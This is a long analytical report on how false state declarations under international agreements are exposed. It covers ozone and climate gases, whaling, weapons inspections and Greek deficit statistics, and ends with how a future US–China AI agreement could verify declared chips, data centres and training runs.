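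CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so scientists can estimate global emissions from a few remote stations. They measure how fast the concentration is falling and calculate how fast it would fall if nobody released any more. The difference gives the emissions. Emissions won't be zero even if every country obeys the ban, because old foam and refrigerators continue to leak, but these leaks should generally decline as the stock of old products shrinks.

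In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the American agency NOAA, and colleagues reported in Nature that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. Changes in air movement high in the atmosphere might explain up to half of the apparent increase. The researchers thought someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

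Finding the source of the CFC-11 required monitoring stations closer to it. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (Nature, 2019) used weather models to trace the origin of CFC-11 spikes measured on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Annual emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from regions without suitable stations, including other parts of China.

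In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 of the Chinese foam companies it had contacted, in ten provinces, had acknowledged using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap and worked well. Chinese inspectors also found some illegal production, but officials said it was much too small to account for the measurements.

None of this shows that the Chinese government knew its reports were untrue. Atmospheric measurements can locate emissions in a region, but they cannot establish what officials had been told. Small factories had good reasons to hide illegal production from Beijing, and local officials may have protected them. If the national government reported in good faith, its declarations were incorrect but not deliberately falsified.

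The measurements were useful even without proof of intent. China stepped up inspections and penalties after the scientists published their results. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions in 2019 were 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, below the 2014–2018 average. Emissions from eastern China fell too. The crackdown may have worked, or the exposure may have frightened producers into stopping.

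### HFC-23 and the missing reductions

HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Factories produce it as a by-product of making another chemical, HCFC-22, and can burn it instead of releasing it. From about 2015, China and India, which make most of the world's HCFC-22, reported large increases in the amount of HFC-23 they destroyed.

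If these reports had been right, global HFC-23 emissions would have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020, in Nature Communications, that emissions had instead risen, reaching 15,900 tonnes in 2018, plus or minus 900, then the highest on record. They concluded that factories had probably destroyed less HFC-23 than countries reported, or that someone was making a lot of undeclared HCFC-22.

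From 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol required its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. In 2024 Ben Adam and colleagues estimated that global emissions had peaked at 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019 and fallen to 14,000 ± 900 tonnes in 2023. The 2023 figure was still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China were well above the reported level, though China did not account for all of the global excess.

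The discrepancy is too large to be measurement error, but it doesn't show who lied or whether the Chinese or Indian government knew. The Chinese government subsidised the destruction of HFC-23 for several years, so a factory that saved money by switching off its incinerator would have had a reason to deceive the government as well. But relatively few factories make HCFC-22, so a government can monitor them much more easily than thousands of foam workshops. It also becomes harder for officials to claim that nobody warned them as the measurements continue to disagree with the reports.

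## Whether confidential reporting makes states more truthful: the argument since the 1990s

Air samples and laboratory tests can expose a false declaration, but specialists in international law and politics have disagreed since the early 1990s about what would persuade a state to file a true one. Some think that most governments want to comply and will admit problems to a treaty body that helps them in private. Others think that governments keep burdensome promises only if they expect to be caught and punished for cheating.

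### The managerial and enforcement schools

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out what became known as the managerial view, that treaty bodies should treat most violations as problems to solve. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to reconsider it every time, and most states feel some obligation to keep their word. When a state breaks a rule, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, or because the state lacks the money or skill to comply or needs more time.

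Their evidence included the early years of the Montreal Protocol, when only about half the members fully reported their use of CFCs. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't compile the figures without help, so threatening them would have achieved little.

Chayes and Chayes wanted treaty bodies to be open about how members performed, but their diagnosis supports a case for confidentiality. If a government has failed because it has too few trained staff, publicity embarrasses it without fixing anything, while the chance to get help in private gives it a reason to describe the problem accurately.

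The best evidence for this comes from aviation. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report. They have sent in well over a million reports. However, the waiver covers only unintentional mistakes, so the scheme provides little evidence about people who broke a rule on purpose and want to keep breaking it.

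George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties with little enforcement, but argued that this is often because states sign treaties that require little of them. For example, if no country has more than 80 warships, they will all comply with a treaty limit of 100 each without changing anything.

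Downs and his colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Each state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty while the others comply, so a deeper treaty needs a stronger threat of punishment. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) similarly distinguished whether states comply with a rule from whether the rule changes what they do.

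In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth (how much an agreement demands of states) and the strength of enforcement was 0.74. This shows that negotiators tend to put enforcement into demanding treaties, but not that the enforcement made states comply. Compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is more direct evidence against the managerial view. The protocol's text was clear and its members had enough time to comply, yet members with greater political capacity did not comply better.

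The two schools may be describing different states. The BWC required almost nothing of a country that had never wanted biological weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had to give up a programme that its leaders were expanding. A high average rate of compliance would therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about the Soviet Union.

A treaty body can also combine the two approaches. John Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models how agencies deal with companies. In the model, cooperation can last only if the agency punishes evasion but forgives companies that return to compliance, and if the companies care enough about future dealings to pass up a quick gain. The Soviet whaling industry did not meet the last condition, because its managers could lose their jobs for missing the annual target.

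### The case for naming offenders in public

Many treaties impose no fines, so damage to a state's reputation may be the only penalty. Publishing declarations also lets scientists, journalists and rival companies look for errors at no cost to the treaty body.

Norway provides some evidence that publicity makes people more honest. In 2001 newspapers put the country's tax records online, where anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015), in *Taxes on the Internet*, estimated that business owners' reported income rose by about 3% in places where the records had previously been hard to see. The effect is small, and a government hiding a weapons programme has more at stake than a business owner reporting income.

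The objection to publicly naming violators is that officials will admit less if newspapers and rival governments treat each admission as a scandal. The IWC's self-reported record of infractions, for example, made an honest government look worse than one that lied.

This objection applies mainly to publicising what states admit. A treaty body could handle admissions quietly and publicise the falsehoods it discovers itself, which would discourage lying without discouraging honesty. But it would need some way to detect those falsehoods.

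### When an unchecked statement is believable

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can still learn something from cheap talk, but how much depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree.

Suppose a state has between 0 and 100 missiles, with every number equally likely, and its rival wants to build as many as the state has. The state would prefer the rival to build 10 fewer. A state with 60 missiles would declare 50 if the rival believed exact figures, so the rival can't believe them.

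A vaguer declaration can be honest. The state says "few" if it has under 70 missiles and "many" if it has more, and the rival responds by building 35 or 85, the midpoint of each range. A state with exactly 70 would like the rival to build 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it doesn't care which word it uses. With fewer than 70 missiles it does better by saying "few", and with more by saying "many", so it has no reason to lie.

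If the state wants its rival to build at least 25 fewer missiles than the state has, the rival no longer learns anything. A state secretly violating a treaty is in much the same position, because it always wants others to believe it is complying.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons extended the theory in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), finding that confidentiality can make a speaker either more or less honest. A health ministry might admit an outbreak to an international agency in private but deny it in public to protect tourism. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, wanted the United Nations to believe that Iraq had disarmed and Iran to suspect that it hadn't. He could have told each what suited him in private, but a public statement could not serve both purposes.

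### How much checking is enough

The inspection game is a simple model of when a state will cheat if someone might catch it. Say a state gains *b* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *c* from one that somebody does, and the chance of detection is *p*. If complying is worth zero, violating is worth

(1 − p)b − pc.

This is positive when *p* is below b/(b + c). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. The state violates if the chance of detection is below 20% and complies if it is higher.

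The chance of detection is usually lower than the chance of a visit. If inspectors who visit the site of a violation notice it only half the time, they have to visit that site at least 40% of the time to reach the threshold. At a site they never visit, the chance of detection may be close to zero.

The threshold also depends on what other governments do with the evidence. If *c* falls from 40 to 10, the chance of detection, *p*, has to reach 50% to deter a violation, and if nobody will act on violations, even certain detection won't deter them. Norwegian whalers never raised their suspicions of the Soviet fleets at the IWC, so *c* was very low even when *p* wasn't.

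In the full game, the inspector also chooses whether to inspect. Inspections cost money, so an inspector who was sure that everyone was complying would stop, and states would then start cheating. Suppose each inspection costs 1, always finds a violation if there is one, and is worth 25 to the inspector when it does. An inspection is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 1 in 25, or 4%. In equilibrium, the inspector checks 20% of the time and the state cheats 4% of the time.

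A harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this version of the game. If *c* rises from 40 to 90, inspectors can check half as often, and the state still cheats 4% of the time. Inspectors can make cheating unprofitable if they commit in advance to checking slightly more than 20% of the time, and do so even when they expect to find nothing. This is a good reason for treaties to fix a minimum number of inspections.

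A small extension of the game shows what confidentiality can achieve. Imagine that the state has already cheated and must now decide what to report. If it admits the violation, it gives up the gain and suffers some further cost *a*, such as embarrassment. It prefers to admit the violation if *a* is less than pc − (1 − p)b. Using the same numbers as before:

| Chance of detecting a false report | Highest cost at which the state would still admit the violation |
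|---|---|
| 0% | −10 (others would have to pay it 10) |
| 10% | −5 (others would have to pay it 5) |
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 15 |

Confidentiality lowers *a*, at best to the point where a state loses nothing by admitting a violation. In this example, that is enough only if the chance of detection is above 20%. Below that level, a state that benefits from its violation will lie in a confidential declaration as readily as in a public one. But a state that gains nothing from its violation and needs help to end it may come forward even when nobody is checking, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

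Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found a related result for companies that report their own pollution. Under plausible conditions, lower fines for breaking the standard led to more compliance, because more polluters reported honestly and the regulator could then make them clean up. The result depends on the regulator having a separate way to catch and penalise false reports.

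### When checks expose too much

Checks strong enough to deter cheating may also reveal things that a state has good reason to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to show enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to defeat it. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, explains that monitoring can reveal a state's other capabilities or give a rival targets.

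Suppose an agreement between two states would save one of them 6 in military spending, but inspections with a 20% chance of catching a violation would expose secrets worth 8. That state refuses, even if it intends to comply. It might accept weaker inspections that expose secrets worth only 2, but if those have a 5% chance of catching a violation, they won't deter anyone. Both states then build weapons they would rather not pay for.

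Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had some reason to worry about what inspectors would learn. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. But Iraq was also hiding biological weapons from UNSCOM in the early 1990s, so fear of spying can't explain all of its obstruction.

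A government can also use security as an excuse. One test is whether it still refuses a check that would reveal little beyond the fact in question. The Soviet Union long resisted foreign observers on its whaling factory ships, and security can't explain this, because observers counting whales would have learned few military secrets.

Some checks, such as the air measurements of CFC-11 from eastern China, largely avoid the conflict. The small plutonium samples from North Korea also revealed little else, though access to the suspected waste sites would have been more intrusive.

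Keeping the results confidential can help here too. A state may let in IAEA inspectors because it trusts the agency not to publish its commercial and military secrets. This is a stronger argument for confidentiality than the claim that it makes governments candid, because it holds even for a dishonest state, as long as that state accepts a check it would otherwise refuse.

### Greece's deficit reports

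Greece's reports to the European Union help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of checking, because the figures were public throughout but the checks became much stronger in 2010. EU governments report their deficits and debts twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which publishes the figures. Deficits are supposed to stay below 3% of GDP. Greece adopted the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of 1.8% for 1999.

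| Budget year | Earlier figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8% | 3.4% (2004) |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6% (2004) |
| 2008 | 5.0% | 7.7% (October 2009) |
| 2009 | 3.7% (forecast) | 12.5% (October 2009), 15.4% (November 2010) |

The 2004 revisions followed a change of government that March. Eurostat found that Greece had left out a lot of military spending and overstated the surpluses of its social security funds. Ministers from the previous government replied that they had recorded weapons when the army received them, and that their successors had changed the method to make them look bad. Their reply had some merit, because the rules on military purchases were unclear and Eurostat itself later chose to record weapons on delivery. The managerial school's explanation, ambiguous rules, therefore accounts for part of the 2004 revisions.

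In 2005 the European Commission proposed giving Eurostat powers similar to an auditor's. The member governments refused. They allowed Eurostat to make some visits to check a country's methods, but said these must not go beyond "the purely statistical domain". Eurostat still depended heavily on what national officials chose to show it.

Greece changed government again in October 2009, and within weeks the new finance minister more than tripled the deficit forecast for that year. In January 2010 the Commission reported that Greek statistics suffered from poor methods and political interference, and that the authorities had deliberately misreported figures in 2009.

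In July 2010 the member governments gave Eurostat the access they had refused five years earlier, including the right to see the accounts of individual public bodies when it had serious doubts about a country's data. A 2011 law added fines for misreporting, whether deliberate or seriously negligent. Spain was the first country to pay one, €18.93 million in 2015, because the Valencia region had failed to report some of its health spending.

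Greek figures have been much more reliable since then. Eurostat has accepted them without reservations since November 2010, according to *Eurostat*, an October 2026 Greek news report from euro2day.gr. But in the same year, Greece created a more independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began lending to the country and examining its budget closely. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from Eurostat's new powers alone.

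The earlier record shows that publicity was not enough. Bond investors could read the figures and had billions of euros at stake, but until 2008 they lent to Greece at interest rates close to Germany's. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch and colleagues, 2011) found that Greece's public figures departed from Benford's law more than those of any other euro country. Under this law, which many sets of real data follow, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. The departure isn't proof of fraud, and the paper came out after the crisis had begun.

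### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked at the IMF, took charge of ELSTAT in August 2010. That November he reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4% to Eurostat, which accepted the figure. His critics accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsher spending cuts. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011 and charged him in 2013, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association.

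The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) describes how courts cleared Georgiou three times of the charges over the deficit itself, because the first two decisions didn't stand. In a separate slander case, an appeals court upheld a one-year sentence in March 2017. The Supreme Court later annulled it on technical grounds, and time had run out for a new trial.

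The longest-lasting charge against Georgiou was violation of duty. Prosecutors said he should have let ELSTAT's board vote on the figures before he sent them to Eurostat, though it makes little sense to vote on what the deficit was. A court acquitted him in 2016, but another retried him in 2017, convicted him and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The International Statistical Institute, or ISI (2025), replied that he had followed the European code of practice, which calls for professional independence.

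The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in March 2023 that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, partly because the Greek courts had ignored his request to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the code. The Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023).

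Greece's Supreme Court then agreed to reopen Andreas Georgiou's case. In September 2025 a deputy prosecutor recommended annulling his conviction, as *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) recounts. The court annulled it a year later, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September. bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) described the decision as the end of his prosecution.

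The inspection game treats a state as one decision-maker, but officials face their own risks. Greece as a whole probably gained from having credible statistics again, but Georgiou, who corrected them, spent 15 years in court. An official elsewhere who discovers a false declaration could reasonably conclude from his experience that it is safer to leave it uncorrected. James Cochran, a statistician, argued in Amstat News that institutions should protect honest statistics so that the work doesn't require heroism.

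### Comparing the cases

The table below covers the main cases.

| Declaration | Confidential or public | Checked or unchecked | How the falsehood surfaced | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whale catches before 1972 | Open to other IWC members | Unchecked | Soviet biologists and their records | About 45 years |
| Japanese sperm whale lengths | Open to researchers | Unchecked before 1972 | Comparison with true Soviet records | About 50 years |
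| Soviet biological sites, 1987 | Confidential | Unchecked | Defector, then a Russian admission | 2 years in private, 5 in public |
| American biodefence projects | Confidential | Unchecked | Newspaper report | Probably a few years |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | Confidential | Checked | Laboratory samples | Under a year |
| Iraqi biological weapons, 1991 | Confidential | Checked | Suppliers' records, then a defection | About 4 years |
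| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | Confidential | Checked, mainly at declared sites | Samples, then the fall of the government | Months for some gaps, over 12 years for others |
| CFC-11 production (intent unproven) | Public | Checked from outside | Air measurements | About 6 years |
| Greek deficits before 2010 | Public | Weakly checked | Changes of government and Eurostat's inquiries | 4 years for 1999 |

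The lack of checks seems to have done far more damage than confidentiality. Rival whalers and scientists could see the Soviet Union's whaling figures, yet the figures stayed false for decades. North Korea's declaration was confidential, and inspectors found the contradiction within a year. Publishing it would have added little, because nobody could have found the hidden plutonium from the declaration alone.

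Confidentiality did some harm. British and American secrecy about Pasechnik's evidence left other BWC parties less able to judge the Soviet declarations. If the American declarations had been public in 2001, scientists who knew about the secret biodefence projects could have noticed that those projects were missing.

Confidentiality alone did not lead any state in the table to admit a deliberate violation. Russia's 1992 admission came after two years of private pressure based on a defector's evidence, and Iraq's admissions followed inspectors' discoveries and Kamel's defection. Checks did not make these governments truthful from the start either. North Korea responded to exposure by refusing inspections, and Syria kept amending its declaration without completing it.

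South Korea is a better example of leniency and checks working together. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists at a government laboratory had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. Inspectors had gained wider access six months earlier and were already asking about the country's laser research. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer South Korea to the Security Council. The government said it hadn't known about the experiments, so its earlier declarations may have been incorrect rather than deliberately false.

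The comparison covers too few cases to show whether confidential reporting makes states more truthful. Most of the checked declarations came from states that other governments already distrusted, and these states also differed from the other declaring states in how much they had to hide.

Tax returns provide a cleaner test, since the same people report several kinds of income on one confidential form. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a Danish experiment in which the tax authority audited thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. Employers and banks report wages and interest to the authority independently, and taxpayers concealed almost none of this income. They concealed more than a third of the income that no one else reported. Confidentiality was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. States may behave differently from taxpayers, but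 the result fits the inspection game well.

### Falsehoods that nobody has found

Researchers can study only the false declarations that someone has exposed, so they cannot calculate from these cases how often states lie. The same limit can make good checks look bad.

Suppose two treaties have 100 members each, one with strong checks and the other with none. Under the first, five members lie and inspectors expose four of them. Under the second, 30 members lie and defectors or journalists expose three. A historian who counted the known cases would conclude that the first treaty had more liars, although the second had six times as many.

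The known cases also overrepresent governments that fell, such as the Soviet Union's and Assad's, because a stable government can keep its archives closed and its former officials quiet. The small number of known falsehoods from stable governments is therefore weak evidence that they told the truth.

Some of confidentiality's successes are probably hidden too. If a government privately admits and corrects a violation, neither it nor the treaty body has much reason to tell anyone. The table would omit these cases even if there were many, so the record may understate the support for the managerial school.

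Chayes and Chayes wrote that nobody can establish the overall level of compliance with international agreements, and that it is only a working assumption that states usually comply, or that they cheat whenever it suits them. Random audits could give a real estimate, as they did in the Danish tax study. Treaty bodies could choose some inspection sites at random, but this would measure only how often states lie about the sites they declare.

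## What AI rivals would declare and how a false declaration could be found, 2023–2026

As of early December 2026, no agreement requires the United States and China to exchange declarations about AI. They came closest in September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when the White House and China's State Council each announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would create a communication channel for incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the State Council used "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and neither quoted passage mentions reporting chips, data centres or training runs.

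A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the incident channel as a way to move from opacity to greater transparency, according to the newsletter article *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (Prompt Guy, 2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

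An incident notice is a kind of declaration, and it can be false, as the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was. The new channel will probably work best for accidents that both governments want to contain.

### What states would declare

Researchers have proposed much more demanding exchanges. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest that any organisation with thousands of advanced AI chips should declare which chips it owns and how it uses them. Under an international agreement, governments would be responsible for the companies on their territory.

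| Item | What the declaration would contain | Main danger if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, owner and location | A rival learns how much computing power the state has |
| Data centres | Location and the chips inside | A rival could choose military targets |
| Training runs | Code, data, hardware use and the finished model | A rival could copy the model |
| Evaluation results | Test scores, with proof of which model took the test | A rival learns what the model can do |

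Baker and colleagues consider ownership much less sensitive than use. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. Training runs are harder to declare because the declaration would include the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without paying to develop it.

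A state would therefore not hand these files to its rival, but it could load them into computers that both sides had inspected. These computers would take in large amounts of data and output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Another option is Confidential Computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without seeing each other's files. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic, although the feature probably wouldn't withstand a determined attack by a major state.

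A state could also falsify evaluation results by submitting a different model from the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests comparing the code and weights of the tested model with those of the model in use. But even if the state submits the right model, other states learn little from a poor test, and researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous abilities.

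If a company deceived its own government, other states would need a way to tell who was to blame. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud providers to report the violations they find, so that failure to report would suggest complicity. The test is rough because an honest government can also miss a violation.

A state could falsify its declaration in all the usual ways. It could omit a data centre, understate how much computation it had done, or describe a prohibited training run as something harmless. It could also invent work to account for chip time spent on something else, much as Soviet officials probably invented fin whales to account for oil from protected species.

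### Checking how a state uses its declared chips

Most designs for checking declared chips depend on accounting for chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 7 million of these went to the declared work, at most 200,000 are left for anything else. The verifier then asks whether that would be enough for a violation.

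Confirming the declared work is the hard part, and researchers have suggested several ways to do it:

- Re-running: the verifier picks random pieces of a declared training run, repeats them on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the results roughly match. However, a state might be able to produce a convincing record of training that it never did, so the verifier would need further tests for forgeries.
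- Sensors: meters record each chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Chips that use more power than the declared work needs may be doing something else as well. These measurements are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could fall within the margin of error.
- Network taps: devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, which analysts compare with the declared work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware around the chips, and encrypted data are no use without the key.
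- Records made by the chips themselves: each chip signs a statement of what it has run. This gives the clearest view, but only if the owner can't tamper with the chip.

Security chips have a discouraging record against tampering. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip with a high security certification. If the chips already in use proved insecure, a treaty might require states to replace them. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

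*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a newer design that records what enters and leaves the whole data centre. The verifier calculates a hash of all the traffic and notes the time. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data changes the code. The verifier can later ask the state to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This avoids relying on the state's own chips, but it doesn't help find undeclared data centres.

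Inspectors could also limit what chips can do, so they might not have to identify every job. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to the outside. Each group could answer users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. If this left too much doubt, they could require the owner to switch the chips off, then check that the chips stayed off.

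### Finding chips that nobody declared

None of these methods helps with chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of mainly searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state could use many small data centres instead of one conspicuous one. But the chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which depend on even fewer suppliers, such as ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

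Tracking new chips doesn't account for the millions already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives 20.2 million as the best public count of advanced AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings for only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more.

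A treaty's first inventory would be especially important. If a state left chips out of it, as North Korea left plutonium out of its first report, inspectors could track every later shipment perfectly and still miss the undeclared chips.

Large data centres are fairly easy to see. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too big for the building. In one analysis, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. With about 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and with 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips, and that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding it.

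These limits are uncertain because they rest largely on that single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. They still create a serious problem for strict agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. It would combine inspections with satellite and thermal images and electricity records, but the images and electricity records would be almost useless for finding so few chips. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and on people who knew where the chips were.

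### What inspectors could use now

| Method | What it tests | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, counting visits and cameras | Location of declared chips | Available within a year if states allow access |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Available now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All parts of a declaration | Available now, with uncertain reliability |
| Re-running and sensors | Use of declared chips | Needs research, especially on forgeries |
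| Secure processors attached to chips | Location and use | One to two years to develop and about a year to produce and fit |
| Secure features inside new chips | Location and use | At least two years to develop, then over a year to replace old chips |

Scher and Thiergart estimated the development times in November 2024. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as proposed but unfinished. Funding has been small compared with the billions the industry spends. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for attached secure processors in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million more for hardware methods in 2025.

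If the United States and China signed an agreement next year, they would therefore have to check it mainly with inspectors, cameras and human sources. These could establish where most of the declared chips were, but would give much weaker evidence of what the chips were doing.

### An illustrative example: 100,000 missing accelerators

The following numbers are invented. An outside estimate puts a country's stock at 1,000,000 accelerators (AI chips), give or take 10%, and the country declares 900,000. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of this in practice. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the 100,000 missing chips could perform

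100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. Both laws impose duties on these models but don't ban them. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both require licenses starting at 10^25 and ban training above 10^27.

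| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty | 7 hours | 320 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; licensing in two proposals | 3 days | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29 days | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | Ban in two proposals | 289 days | 320,000 |

The missing chips could therefore train a model using about 30 times the European compute threshold and three times the Californian one, but they would need more than nine months to reach 10^27 operations.

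The missing chips may not exist, however, just as Blix cautioned that Iraq's unaccounted-for chemical agent might not. The true stock could be anywhere from 900,000 to 1,100,000, so the declaration might be complete or might omit 200,000 chips. If the 10% margin is a 95% range, an agency that checked 40 honest countries should expect about one estimate at least this far above a complete declaration. Some chips may also have broken, or their owners may have resold them abroad.

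The gap is still a good reason to ask questions. A government that has kept sales and disposal records should be able to explain much of it, and inspectors could check a sample of the explanations. A single site with all 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide because it would use about 100 megawatts, but several dozen small sites would be easier to hide.

Counting a country's whole stock of chips can't enforce the stricter thresholds, even with a much better estimate. Reaching 10^25 operations in 90 days takes only 3,200 chips, or 0.3% of the stock, so the estimate would have to be about 30 times more precise to reveal that many missing. The country could also declare every chip and misuse some of them. Secretly diverting 11% of its 900,000 declared chips would provide as much computing power as the missing 100,000. A government that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weaker,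 so improving only one may achieve little.

### How well the older cases fit

Soviet whalers broke the rules because they couldn't meet their production targets legally, and officials lied to protect the plan. A limit on AI could create similar pressure if leaders told officials both to obey it and to keep up with a rival. But an AI developer with a fixed amount of computation can still improve its models through better algorithms and data, whereas the whalers had no legal substitute for the protected whales. This may make cheating less tempting, at least while such improvements continue.

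Japanese observers on Soviet ships had little reason to report violations, since Soviet observers were sailing on Japanese ships. The United States and China compete so intensely over AI that each would normally be glad to expose the other. They might become less willing if both were secretly exceeding the same limit, because accusing the other could lead to being accused in return. Inspectors from a neutral organisation would reduce this risk, but they would take longer to organise and would lack the intelligence that a major state gathers. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

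The biological weapons programme was hidden in plants that also made medicines. AI chips are even more flexible, because the same chips can be used to train a prohibited model one week and answer customers' questions the next without being moved. A visitor would therefore learn almost nothing from looking at them. But chips don't multiply as germs do, so inspectors can count them. Inspectors can also repeat a computation and compare the results, whereas a clean fermenter contains no record of what once grew in it.

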